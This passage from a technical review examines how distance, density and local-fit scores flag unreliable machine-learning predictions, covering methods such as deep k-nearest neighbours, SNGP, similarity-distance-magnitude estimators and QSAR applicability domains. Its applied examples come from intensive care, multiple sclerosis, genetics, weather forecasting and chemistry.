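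### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The trust score uses one layer at a time. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, instead checked whether all the layers support the same answer. Their method works on a network that is already trained:

- At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to that of the new input.
- For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
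- Compute the same count for several hundred held-out examples, using their true labels.
- Give each possible label a score equal to the share of held-out examples whose nonconformity is at least as high.

The method predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. Suppose a network with four layers receives a picture of a digit, and 240 of the picture's 300 neighbours across those layers are sevens. The nonconformity of "seven" is the number of neighbours with other labels, which is 60. If 30 of 750 held-out examples have a nonconformity of 60 or more, the credibility is 30/750 = 0.04. The large majority for seven is misleading by itself, because 96% of the held-out examples have even more support for their labels.

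Like the trust score, this method tests whether labels agree. It finds the 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, however far away they are, so it detects an unfamiliar input only if the neighbours' labels disagree. Using several layers makes disagreement more likely, because an input that is near sevens at the last layer may be near other digits at earlier layers.

Papernot and McDaniel tested networks on images from outside their training classes. When a network trained on handwritten digits was shown letters, the top probability averaged 33% and credibility averaged 6%. For a network trained on house numbers and shown photographs of animals and objects, the averages were 52% and 15%. Credibility is a rank among held-out examples and the top probability is not, so these averages don't show which score detects unfamiliar images better. For familiar house numbers, the top probability was mostly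 above 80%, but credibility was spread over the whole range. A credibility cut-off low enough to keep the familiar images would therefore let through some unfamiliar ones.

The neighbours may be more useful than the score. A well-known image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The photograph's nearest neighbours in that class were ten pictures of basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours became pictures of tennis players in white on grass. Someone who saw these neighbours could tell at once that the prediction depended on the ball and the background.

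Papernot and McDaniel also hoped that the method would expose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. The method usually assigned low credibility to examples produced by standard attacks. They then tried an attack designed to defeat the method. This attack changes an image until its first-layer representation resembles that of another class. It succeeded on 70% of the house numbers, although the altered images also looked ambiguous or different to a person.

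### Feature collapse

The distance between two representations reflects only the differences between inputs that the network has preserved. Training rewards a classifier for separating its classes, which it can often do while discarding much of the information in the input. An unfamiliar input may then get nearly the same representation as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse.

Suppose, for example, that a network takes two features, every training input has a second feature of zero, and the network's representation is just the first feature. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same representation, so the distance between them is zero. The density criterion accepts (1, 5) as a perfect match, although no training example has a second feature near 5. No score computed from the representation alone can tell the two inputs apart. The gradient scores in the last section failed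 on a similar input, but another method could detect that input by its unusual gradient.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal collapse either, because collapse concerns inputs that the test data don't contain. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with networks trained on two crescent-shaped classes. One network's representations had collapsed, but it had the same test accuracy as the comparison network.

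### Networks that preserve distances

The usual remedy is to constrain the network during training so that different inputs keep different representations. If h(x) is the representation of x, the constraint is

K_L × d(x, x') ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ K_U × d(x, x')

for all pairs of inputs, with K_L above zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, since two distant inputs can't have nearly the same representation. The upper limit stops a tiny change to the input from moving its representation a long way.

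Developers usually impose both limits with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + r(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the layer's weights to limit how much they can stretch the distance between inputs. If r changes by at most c per unit of distance, and c is below 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, so it can't map two different inputs to the same point.

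This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, one layer can at worst halve a distance, but ten layers can shrink it to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. Both extremes satisfy the constraint, and shrinking a distance to a thousandth is nearly as misleading as shrinking it to zero. The constraint therefore has to be tested in practice. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that it reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input instead, much as Pomerleau's driving network was trained, did not prevent collapse.

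*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer. This layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training data. The prediction depends on the input's distance from both the class boundary and the data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later account of SNGP, treats the two distances as equally important. Suppose a two-class network returns log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. A common approximation divides the log-odds by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. If v is 25, the probability falls to 0.71.

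*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) keeps the ordinary output layer, constrains the representations in the same way, and fits a density to them after training. A low density at a new input indicates that the training data contained little like it.

Both methods need only one network and one pass per prediction, whereas an ensemble of ten networks needs ten of each. SNGP's extra calculation adds little time to a prediction. The main costs lie elsewhere:

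- The network has to be trained with the constraint, so neither method can repair a network that has already collapsed.
- Some common components break the constraint. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their spread, can multiply distances by ten if that spread is 0.1. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP left this component unconstrained, and extends the normalisation to cover it.
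- Someone has to choose the input distance d that the network should preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this is hard for high-dimensional data.

The choice of d is the most fundamental of these problems. If d is the distance between pixels, the network must keep the two striped images apart and may place the grey square between them, even though representations were meant to remove such differences. A network that preserves every difference between inputs avoids collapse, but its distances are as poor as those between raw inputs. If it instead discards everything irrelevant to its classes, its distances are excellent for familiar inputs but may not show when an input is unfamiliar.

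One compromise is to use earlier layers, which usually retain more information about the input. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures density at an intermediate layer. Even if this method worked perfectly, it would mainly help with the density criterion. Bernhardt and colleagues found that better detection of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily improve detection of mistakes on familiar ones.

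### Distance and density in materials science

Materials scientists particularly need the density criterion because they often search for compounds unlike those they already know. In *Analysis of machine learning prediction reliability based on sampling distance evaluation*, Askanazi and Grinberg (2024) used hand-chosen features instead of representations, but the problem they studied, that features are often correlated, affects both.

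Suppose two features have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.4 from the centre of the data, although (1, 1) is ordinary and (1, −1) is a rare combination, like the six-year-old who weighs 90 kg. Askanazi and Grinberg replace each feature with the part that the earlier features don't predict, and put these parts on the same scale. The point (1, 1) is then 1 from the centre, and (1, −1) is 14 away. Finally, they weight the new features by their importance to the model.

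Their score estimates how densely the training data surround the new input. Every training example contributes, and closer ones contribute more, so nobody has to choose a number of neighbours. They tested it with support vector regression, a conventional method suited to small data sets, on 15 sets from materials science and other fields. They sorted the test predictions by score into ten equal groups and compared the average errors. In 13 sets, the rank correlation between a group's position and its average error was at least 0.8. The score also separated large errors from small ones better than the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours did in 13 sets, though only slightly in seven of these. Most of the gain came from removing the correlations.

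A correlation across ten group averages can be high even if individual errors vary widely within each group, so these figures are weak evidence about any single prediction. The score also failed on data about the area burnt by forest fires, where error did not rise with distance. Askanazi and Grinberg attribute this to features that barely predict the burnt area.

They compared their score with a local-error score, a weighted average of the model's errors on similar training examples. The local-error score did much worse, but the model had been trained on those examples, so the comparison isn't evidence against local fit measured on held-out data.

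The computation needed to remove correlations reportedly grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which would rule out large data sets. This estimate may be too pessimistic. For n features and N examples, the standard calculation takes on the order of N × n² operations, so the number of features matters most.

Models that predict the behaviour of atoms and molecules use a related distance. In a review of the field, Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that the direct uncertainty formulas for linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks have the same form:

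σ²(x) = α² × f(x)ᵀ G f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of features that the model assigns to x, measured from their average, and G is the inverse of their covariance over the training data. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, multiplied by a constant. For a neural network, f(x) can be the gradient, as in the Laplace approximation, or the representation at the last hidden layer. Using the last hidden layer takes far less memory. In one widely used program, that layer has 240 nodes by default, so G has 57,600 entries.

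Grasselli and colleagues note that G hardly depends on the recorded answers, so all these formulas, like the Laplace approximation, fail to measure local fit. Developers set α by comparing the formula's uncertainty estimates with actual errors on validation data, but this scales the uncertainty by the same factor for every input.

In *Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials*, Enninful and Khan (2026) examined a trained network's representations of materials for supercapacitors, which store electrical charge. The data included measurements on 122 porous carbons and 18 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals built from metal and organic parts), as well as 102 simulated frameworks. They measured each material's distance from the centre of the data and the density of its neighbourhood. The two measures did not always match, since some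 frameworks far from the centre had close neighbours and some materials near the centre had few.

They combined distance with an uncertainty estimate from random changes to the network, and divided the result into safe, cautionary and unsafe regions. They then added 37 carbons and six materials of another type from outside sources, which tended to fall outside the well-supported region. But these added materials had no recorded capacitance, so they could not check whether the network's predictions for them were worse.

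Enninful and Khan note that their main measure is the difference in capacitance between a material and its nearest neighbour, not prediction error. Like CONFIVE, it tests agreement between labels. These differences were generally larger when the neighbours were farther apart. They also found close neighbours with very different capacitances and only moderate uncertainty. The network's representation did not capture something that matters for capacitance, and a score based only on density would have classed these materials as safe.

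### Language models

The density criterion is hard to apply to a language model because the training text is usually too large to search and often secret, so nobody outside the developer can look up the examples nearest to a question. A set of reference questions has to take the place of the training text. The model answers them, someone marks each answer right or wrong, and a new question is then compared with the reference questions.

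Replacing the training data with reference questions changes what density measures. A question about medieval law may be far from every reference question even if the training text covers the subject thoroughly. Its low density would then be a false alarm about the model, but would correctly indicate that nobody has checked the model on such questions. Local fit is less affected because it requires only examples on which the model's errors are known, and the reference questions are held-out data as long as they were not in the training text. However, written answers are harder to grade than a classifier's labels, which are either right or wrong. A paragraph can be partly right, and two correct paragraphs may have few words in common.

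Similarity-distance-magnitude estimators use a language model as a classifier, which avoids the problem of marking. A small additional network, the adaptor, predicts a document's label from the language model's representation of it, and the adaptor's training documents serve as the reference set. The estimate depends on the three things in the method's name. Similarity reflects how many of the document's nearest neighbours have the predicted label and were themselves predicted correctly. Distance reflects how far the document is from the training data, and magnitude is the strength of the network's output. Similarity is a form of local fit and distance corresponds to density, so the method combines both criteria with the model's confidence.

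One way to use distance is to shrink the network's output scores when a document is far from the training data. If the scores for two classes differ by 3, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.95. Multiplying both scores by 0.3 lowers this to 0.71, about the same effect as a variance of 25 in the earlier example. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) tested a version that uses distance in this way but leaves out similarity, and found that it tended to reject too many documents.

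*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) reports results for classifying documents as positive or negative in sentiment. The first row of the table applies to both the ordinary adaptor and the new estimator, which were equally accurate before rejecting anything. Coverage is the share of predictions that each rule accepts:

| Rule for accepting a prediction | Accuracy when accepted | Coverage |
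|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 96.8% | 100% |
| Softmax probability | 98.9% | 87% |
| Softmax after calibration | 99.0% | 84% |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude, cautious estimate | 99.6% | 65% |

Out of 1,000 documents, the softmax rule would accept 870 and get about ten of them wrong. The cautious estimate would accept 650 and get about three wrong. It would avoid about seven errors but leave another 220 documents for someone to check. Rejecting 220 of the softmax rule's documents at random would remove only two or three errors, so the cautious estimate is better than chance at choosing which documents to reject. But a stricter cut-off on the softmax probability would also do better than chance, and these figures don't show which method would make fewer errors if both accepted the same number of documents.

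The cautious estimate was 99.6% accurate on both positive and negative documents, while the softmax rule was 99.5% accurate on one class and 98.3% on the other. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* defines a high-reliability region by setting accuracy requirements for each class. It suggests processing documents in that region automatically and using the estimate to decide which of the others should go to a more expensive model or a person.

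In the same tests, estimators built directly on the language models, without an adaptor, were also overconfident on familiar sentiment data. With an adaptor, every estimator reached its target accuracy, including the plain softmax. The adaptor therefore accounts for much of the improvement on documents like those in the reference set, leaving less to correct using neighbours and distance.

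## Do the scores single out wrong predictions in medicine and weather forecasting?

Most of the tests described so far took their test inputs from the same data set as the training inputs, so few were far enough from the training data for the density criterion to reject. Several applied studies deliberately used test inputs that differed from the training inputs, or used weather forecasts, where conditions change naturally. A useful score must reduce errors among the accepted predictions without rejecting too many correct ones. It should also identify wrong predictions better than the model's own probability does.

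### Deaths in intensive care

Nicora and colleagues tested both criteria on records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained it only on men to simulate a group missing from the training data, then tested it on 893 other men and 2,273 women.

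Nicora and colleagues' density score checks one feature at a time. For each feature, they find each class's borders in the training data, which are its extreme values and the values closest to the other class. Suppose survivors had results between 4 and 10 on some blood test, and patients who died had results between 12 and 20. A new result of 25 lies beyond the highest border, and a result of 11 falls in the gap between the classes, so either would become a new border if the patient joined the training data. The score is 1 minus the share of features on which the new patient would set a new border. With 20 features and two such results, it is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores correlations between features, so the six-year-old who weighs 90 kg would pass.

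For local fit, they measure the model's accuracy on the nearest training examples. They accept a prediction only if both scores reach their cut-offs.

They compared this rule with the forest's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its predicted probabilities. With two classes, the entropy of the forest's average probability depends only on how far that probability is from 0.5, so this is close to a comparison with the model's own probability. They chose the cut-offs for density and for uncertainty on a validation set, which also contained only men. The published counts give these results for the 3,166 test patients, 15% of whom received a wrong prediction:

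| Rule | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among refused | Correct predictions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit | 1,424 (45%) | 0% | 27% | 1,265 (47%) |
| Forest's uncertainty | 2,139 (68%) | 6% | 34% | 679 (25%) |

The criteria accepted 1,424 predictions, none of them wrong, whereas a random choice of the same number would have included about 215 errors. The counts of missed deaths add up to ten fewer than the total, but even if all ten were among the accepted predictions, fewer than 1% of these would be wrong. However, the criteria also rejected almost half of the correct predictions.

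The model also performed poorly. It predicted death for only 61 patients and missed 447 of the 478 deaths. It made 477 mistakes in all, one fewer than a rule that always predicts survival would have made. When a model predicts survival for nearly everyone, its accuracy on a patient's neighbours is close to the share of those neighbours who survived. The local-fit score therefore probably acted as a second predictor of death, much like the label agreement in the combined score of Henriques and colleagues.

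An error-free group of this size is therefore surprising. It would mean that the neighbours' outcomes identified safe patients far better than the forest did, although both used the same measurements. One split of one data set isn't enough to establish this. The accepted group also contained only eight predictions of death, so a doctor would have learned mainly which patients were safe.

The table doesn't show which rule is better, because they accept different numbers of predictions. The criteria would have to accept another 715 to match the uncertainty rule. If these came at random from the predictions the criteria refused, they would add about 195 errors, more than the 129 among the predictions the uncertainty rule accepted. If the uncertainty rule instead kept a random 1,424 of its accepted predictions, about 86 would be wrong, compared with none for the criteria. A fair test would tighten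 the uncertainty cut-off until both rules accepted the same number of predictions, then count the errors.

The missing group had little effect on either rule. The criteria accepted 47% of the predictions for men and 44% of those for women, and the uncertainty rule accepted 70% and 66%. The forest was only slightly less accurate for women, so a large difference in acceptance rates would have been a mistake. But the small gap in accuracy also made the experiment a weak test of the density criterion.

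Nicora and colleagues created a stronger shift with simulated data. They drew two overlapping classes of points with two features each, trained a forest on about 800 points, and then moved many of the test points of one class. They used the AUC to measure how well the forest told the classes apart within the accepted and the refused predictions. With the density and local-fit criteria, the AUC was 0.86 among accepted predictions and 0.64 among refused ones. With the uncertainty rule, it was 0.75 and 0.72, so the rule hardly separated good predictions from bad. It accepted most of the misclassified points in the shifted cluster and refused points in an area where the forest was mostly right. This can happen because a decision tree's output stays constant beyond the last training point, so all the trees may give the same confident prediction for an input far from the data.

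Another experiment on the intensive-care records used a logistic regression and a shift in patients' age. Nicora and colleagues report that here too the model's predicted probability can be a less useful guide when patients differ from the training patients.

### Replacing the training data with two models

The border method needs the training data to find a new patient's neighbours, but a hospital may be unable to share its records with everyone who uses the model. In *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024) replaced the records with two trained models, one for each criterion.

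The method checks density with an autoencoder, which has one network that compresses an input into a short code and another that reconstructs the input from the code. The autoencoder learns only from the training data, so it should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The method rejects a prediction if the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction exceeds a cut-off. Pomerleau's driving network used reconstruction in much the same way in 1992.

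A second classifier handles local fit. Peracchio and colleagues train it as follows:

- add random noise to the training examples to create many synthetic points;
- find the training examples nearest to each synthetic point, and measure the original model's accuracy on them;
- label the point reliable if this accuracy reaches a cut-off, and unreliable otherwise;
- train the second classifier to predict the label from the point's features.

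Once the second classifier is trained, nobody needs the training data to judge a new prediction. But the second classifier can also make mistakes, and Correia notes in a review of such methods that they may only move the reliability problem to the second model. The labels also come from the original model's accuracy on its own training examples, which overstates its accuracy on new inputs wherever it has memorised those examples.

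Peracchio and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two features and a shifted cluster of 1,200 points, with a random forest as the original model. For local fit, they used five neighbours and a cut-off of 85% accuracy. The density cut-off was the 98th percentile of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors on 300 validation points, so about 2% of familiar points would fail. The autoencoder flagged 938 of the 1,200 shifted points (78%), and the rest lay in a region that also contained training points.

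They compared the method with the border method and with the forest's uncertainty. Their table reports Brier scores, which are normally the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Here the other figures in the table show that the calculation used yes-or-no predictions, which makes the Brier score equal to the error rate. The share of predictions that each method accepted can also be estimated from the published figures:

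| Method | Accepted (estimate) | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and second classifier | 61% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Borders and local accuracy | 64% | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| Forest's uncertainty | 67% | 10.3% | 28.9% |

This comparison is fairer than the one on intensive-care patients because the methods accepted similar shares of the predictions. By the same estimate, the autoencoder method rejected about three quarters of the wrong predictions, and the other two rejected a little under 60%. The autoencoder method was somewhat stricter, but that explains only a small part of the difference. It rejected about a third of the correct predictions, while the uncertainty rule rejected a little over a quarter.

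This is the clearest advantage for the criteria over a model's own uncertainty in these studies, but the data had only two features, and the shifted cluster was easy to see on a plot. The border method did no better than uncertainty here, so the advantage depends on how one measures density and local fit.

### Patients with multiple sclerosis

Peracchio and colleagues then tried the density criterion on patients from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Another random forest predicted whether a patient's multiple sclerosis would worsen past a set level of disability. They trained it on 193 patients diagnosed within 500 days of their first symptoms. Of the 202 test patients, 37 had similar delays and 165 had longer ones. They excluded the delay itself from the inputs to both the forest and the autoencoder, so the autoencoder could detect longer delays only through their effects on other features.

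The method flagged 140 of the 202 patients. The median delay was 1,476 days among flagged patients and about 870 among accepted ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Peracchio and colleagues take this as evidence that the method recognises shifted patients even when the cause of the shift is hidden. They also report that the forest did poorly on the test set as a whole but considerably better on the accepted patients.

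The quartiles are less encouraging. A quarter of the 62 accepted patients had delays below 563 days, so at most 16 can have had the familiar short delays, and roughly three quarters or more came from the group with long delays. The method must therefore have refused at least 21 of the 37 familiar patients, more than half.

The choice of cut-off probably explains this. Peracchio and colleagues trained the autoencoder for 10,000 passes through the data and set the cut-off at its largest reconstruction error on the training patients. An autoencoder trained for that long on 193 patients can nearly memorise them, and it will then reconstruct almost any new patient less well. In the simulated test, they avoided this problem by setting the cut-off on validation points. The earlier rule about residuals also applies to density scores, so their cut-off should come from held-out data.

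The method also refused some groups of patients more often than others. It accepted 46% of patients from towns, 14% from rural areas and 10% from cities, a much clearer difference than in diagnostic delay. It refused all five patients who were not white. Such a pattern could show that the training data lack certain kinds of patient, and Peracchio and colleagues see this as a way to detect unfairness. But patients from poorly represented groups would also lose access to the model's predictions more often, including the correct ones.

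*RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, again reports higher accuracy for reliable predictions. It lists sex, residence and eye symptoms as features associated with reliability. In the preprint, the differences for sex and eye symptoms were small enough to be due to chance, so only the link with residence looks firm.

### Ranking genetic variants

Density has also served as a check when the right answers were unavailable. In *An AI-based approach driven by genotypes and phenotypes*, Zucca, Nicora and colleagues (2024) built a model that ranks a patient's genetic variants by how likely each is to cause the patient's rare disease. They trained it on 35 solved cases, with about 7,700 variants each, and entered it in a public challenge whose organisers withheld the answers to the test cases.

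The model uses four features: how harmful the variant appears, how well the associated disease matches the patient's symptoms, whether the variant fits the family's inheritance pattern, and whether the measurement is good quality. Zucca and colleagues used the border score to compare the test variants with the training variants. In every test case, more than 99% of the variants received the highest possible reliability, so the researchers concluded that the two sets of patients were similar and that they could expect good performance.

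When each training patient was left out in turn, the model ranked the true cause first in 27 of 35 cases (77%). In the solved test cases, it ranked the true cause first in 7 of 14 (50%) and among the top five in 10 (71%). With so few test cases, part of the drop could be chance. The result was one of the best in the challenge, and the model also identified the cause of disease in two cases that nobody had solved.

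The near-perfect density scores could hardly have predicted where the model would fail. If at least 99% of a patient's 7,700 variants look familiar, up to 77 do not, and the one or two variants that usually matter could be among them. Two of the features can only be yes or no, so they can never take a new value. Two causes the model missed were in genes with no known link to a disease at the time. The data lacked the fact needed to recognise them, and comparing features can't reveal that.

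In a second test, Zucca and colleagues ran the model on 85 patients with developmental disorders, deliberately including 35 whose disease-causing variant had a low harmfulness score. These scores averaged 0.88 and went down to 0, while every disease-causing variant in the training data had scored above 0.99. The model placed the true cause among the top five for 65 of the 85 patients. A density check would probably have missed the change, because the training data contain thousands of harmless variants with low scores. Low scores were new only among disease-causing variants, and the density criterion doesn't consider whether a variant causes disease.

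### Coronary patients in Coimbra

The gene-variant study accepted nearly all predictions, but a density score can also fail by rejecting nearly all of them, as it did for Correia's coronary patients in Coimbra. The logistic regression predicted whether patients would die from variables used in GRACE, an established risk score for heart patients, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and kidney function. When Correia scored the predictions by subtractive clustering, 81% of the predictions of survival and 97% of the predictions of death scored 0.1 or less.

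The scores carried some information, because errors in predictions of survival were concentrated in that lowest band, a pattern the same method had not shown on the Indonesian hospital records. But a hospital that rejected every prediction in the lowest band would have almost none left, and no prediction of death scored above 0.9.

The combined score, which multiplies density by agreement with the neighbours, did better on the same patients. Adding a density term also improved CONFIVE in the forecasts of hospital admissions. Density therefore seems to help most as a correction to another score.

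### Weather forecasts

Of these applied tests, only the weather study reports on separate rules for density and local fit with the same model. In *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024) tried to improve forecasts for 11 places in Australia. A physical weather model gives average conditions over squares several kilometres wide, which may not suit a particular weather station. Han and colleagues therefore trained a model for each station to correct the physical forecasts of temperature and dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense. They used XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each model learned from nine weeks of data, then forecast the following week. On average, this reduced the typical error by 11% for temperature and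 12% for dew point.

They measured typical error with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight. They used three rules to identify bad forecasts in advance.

The density rule flags a forecast when the model's most important feature is outside its training range. This suits decision trees, which can't continue a trend beyond the data. In late March 2023, for example, the dew point at Archerfield Airport suddenly fell below anything in the previous nine weeks, and the model's forecast was far too high. The rule rarely applied, partly because Han and colleagues had already rescaled the features to keep new values within the old range. In a one-month test, this rescaling lowered the RMSE for temperature by 0.26 °C on average.

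For local fit, they trained a single decision tree to predict the model's errors on the training data. The tree divided the data into regions, such as certain hours of the day with certain winds. They flagged new forecasts in any region that contained at least 1% of the data and had a training RMSE at least twice the overall RMSE.

A region of that size can hide rare failures, so they added a rule based on the three nearest training examples. It flags a forecast if the average error on these examples is at least twice the 90th percentile of all the training errors. For example, if 90% of the training errors are below 1 °C, the errors on the three examples must average at least 2 °C to trigger a flag. If the errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated from one example to the next, the rule would practically never flag anything. It therefore flags forecasts whose three nearest examples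 include several very large errors or a single enormous one.

| Rule | Criterion | Forecasts flagged | RMSE compared with the site's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main feature out of range | Density | 0.5% | Higher at almost all sites, up to twice as high |
| Region with large training errors | Local fit | 7.3% | 1.1 to 1.7 times |
| Three nearest examples | Local fit | – | 0.6 to 1.5 times |
| Any of the three | Both | 5–10% | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

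Han and colleagues describe the ratios for the two local-fit rules as "times greater than average", so a ratio of 1.1 could mean 1.1 or 2.1 times the average. The first reading is probably right, because the region rule supplied most of the flags and the combined figure in the last row is far too low to fit the second. If so, the forecasts that the three-neighbour rule flagged were more accurate than average at some sites.

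The density rule found the largest errors, but the region rule, which checks local fit, caught more of the total error. If the density rule's 0.5% of forecasts have twice the usual RMSE, they account for 2% of the total squared error, while the region rule's 7.3% account for between 9% and 21%. Han and colleagues also tried other ways to apply the density criterion, but none identified bad forecasts better than the check on one main feature. That may be specific to this application, where a few temperature or dew-point readings largely determine the forecast. But two regression studies in Correia's review also support using local fit, because a second model trained to predict the first one's errors worked better than simple measures such as the average distance to other examples.

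The overall benefit was modest. If the rules flag 10% of forecasts, and the RMSE of these is 1.5 times the site's average (the best case in the table), they account for 22.5% of the total squared error. Removing them would lower the site's RMSE by only about 7%, because most of the error comes from forecasts that no rule flagged. Charts of January 2023 at Geraldton show missed errors and false alarms.

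### From past records to daily use

All of these studies used past records. The weather models always made forecasts for the week after their training data, and Correia tested the admissions forecasts on a later year, so these tests resemble daily use more closely than a random split of patients does. The gene-variant challenge hid the answers from its participants. But none of the studies gave the scores to doctors or forecasters while they made decisions, so none could measure whether the scores led to better decisions.

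A score would also be harder to check in daily use. Nicora and colleagues note that their comparison of reliable and unreliable predictions requires the true answers, which may not be available once a model is in use. A hospital could then count the predictions the score marks as unreliable, but not how many of them were correct.

The benefit of refusing a prediction also depends on what replaces it. Han and colleagues suggest that users turn to another source when a forecast is flagged, and the obvious alternative is the physical forecast that their model was built to correct. On 15 January 2023, their rules flagged the model's minimum temperature forecast for Geraldton as unreliable, but it was still closer to the observed temperature than the physical forecast was.

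## When does a score justify accepting a prediction, and can it carry a guarantee?

A reliability score only ranks predictions, so a user also needs a threshold for deciding which to accept. The user accepts predictions that score above the threshold and refuses the rest, perhaps sending those cases to a laboratory or an expert. A threshold is described by its coverage, the share of predictions it accepts, and by the error rate among those accepted predictions. Neither figure means much alone, since a threshold that accepts only one easy case in a thousand may have an error rate of zero.

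Suppose a model predicts whether molecules are toxic, and it is wrong about 100 of 1,000 held-out molecules. A threshold accepts 600 of the predictions, of which 12 are wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its error rate is 12/600, or 2%. The 400 refused predictions include the other 88 errors and 312 correct predictions.

The 2% comes from a sample, so the true rate may be higher. The binomial upper limit shows by how much. If the true rate were 3.2%, a sample of 600 would contain 12 errors or fewer only 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.2%. Stricter thresholds might give these results:

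| Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 11.7% |
| 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 3 | 30% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 150 | 0 | 15% | 0% | 2.0% |

Accepting 300 predictions instead of 600 halves the observed error rate, but the upper limit on the true error rate falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%, because there are fewer predictions to judge by. Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes at least 299 accepted predictions, even if none of them is wrong. The error-free bands in the Indonesian hospital study held about two patients per run, and the upper limit for two patients is 78%.

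These limits assume that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the 1,000 molecules. If the developer tries ten thresholds and keeps the best one, its low error rate will be partly due to luck. To correct for this, the developer can choose the threshold on one held-out set and measure its error rate on another. Alternatively, the developer can compute each of the ten limits at 99.5% confidence, so that all ten hold together with 95% confidence. The limit for 12 errors in 600 then rises to 4.0%.

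How strict the threshold should be depends on what errors and refusals cost. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 50 times as much as a laboratory test that always gives the right answer. The test is then worth running whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. The threshold should therefore depend on the error rate among predictions that only just pass it, rather than the average over all accepted predictions. Relaxing the threshold to accept 600 predictions instead of 300 adds 300 predictions with nine errors, a rate of 3%. The laboratory should have tested those molecules, even though the error rate over all 600 is exactly 2%.

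### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have had to make such decisions formally because regulators use their models. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers that represent its structure. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, encourages the use of QSARs in place of animal tests when experimental data are lacking, provided the models are strictly validated (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013, *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*).

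In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for that validation. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of its fit and predictive ability, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. The applicability domain is the set of inputs on which the model's predictions are considered reliable. The third principle requires developers to define this domain but does not prescribe a method.

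The OECD's current guidance is its (Q)SAR Assessment Framework, first published in 2023. It keeps the five principles for models and adds four for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the applicability domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. An assessor therefore can't treat a prediction as reliable just because the substance is inside the domain.

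Many published models don't meet even the older requirement to define a domain explicitly. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, found that 32 models, about 37% of the total, didn't.

### A separate radius for each training compound

The usual nearest-neighbour domain has one limit for all the data. It refuses a new compound if the average distance to its k nearest training compounds is higher than, say, 95% of the same averages within the training set. Sahigara and colleagues instead give each training compound its own radius:

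- For each training compound, average the distances to its k nearest neighbours.
- From these averages, compute a reference distance, Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1). A quarter of the averages lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3.
- For each training compound, keep the distances to other training compounds that do not exceed the reference. Their average is the compound's radius.
- Accept a new compound if it lies within the radius of at least one training compound.

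If Q1 is 0.8 and Q3 is 1.2, the reference distance is 1.8. If a training compound has others at distances of 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4, its radius is the average of the first three, 1.0. A compound whose nearest neighbour is 2.5 away has no distances to average, so it gets the smallest radius in the training set. An isolated compound therefore can't add a large empty region to the domain, whereas it could with the density threshold of the validity index network.

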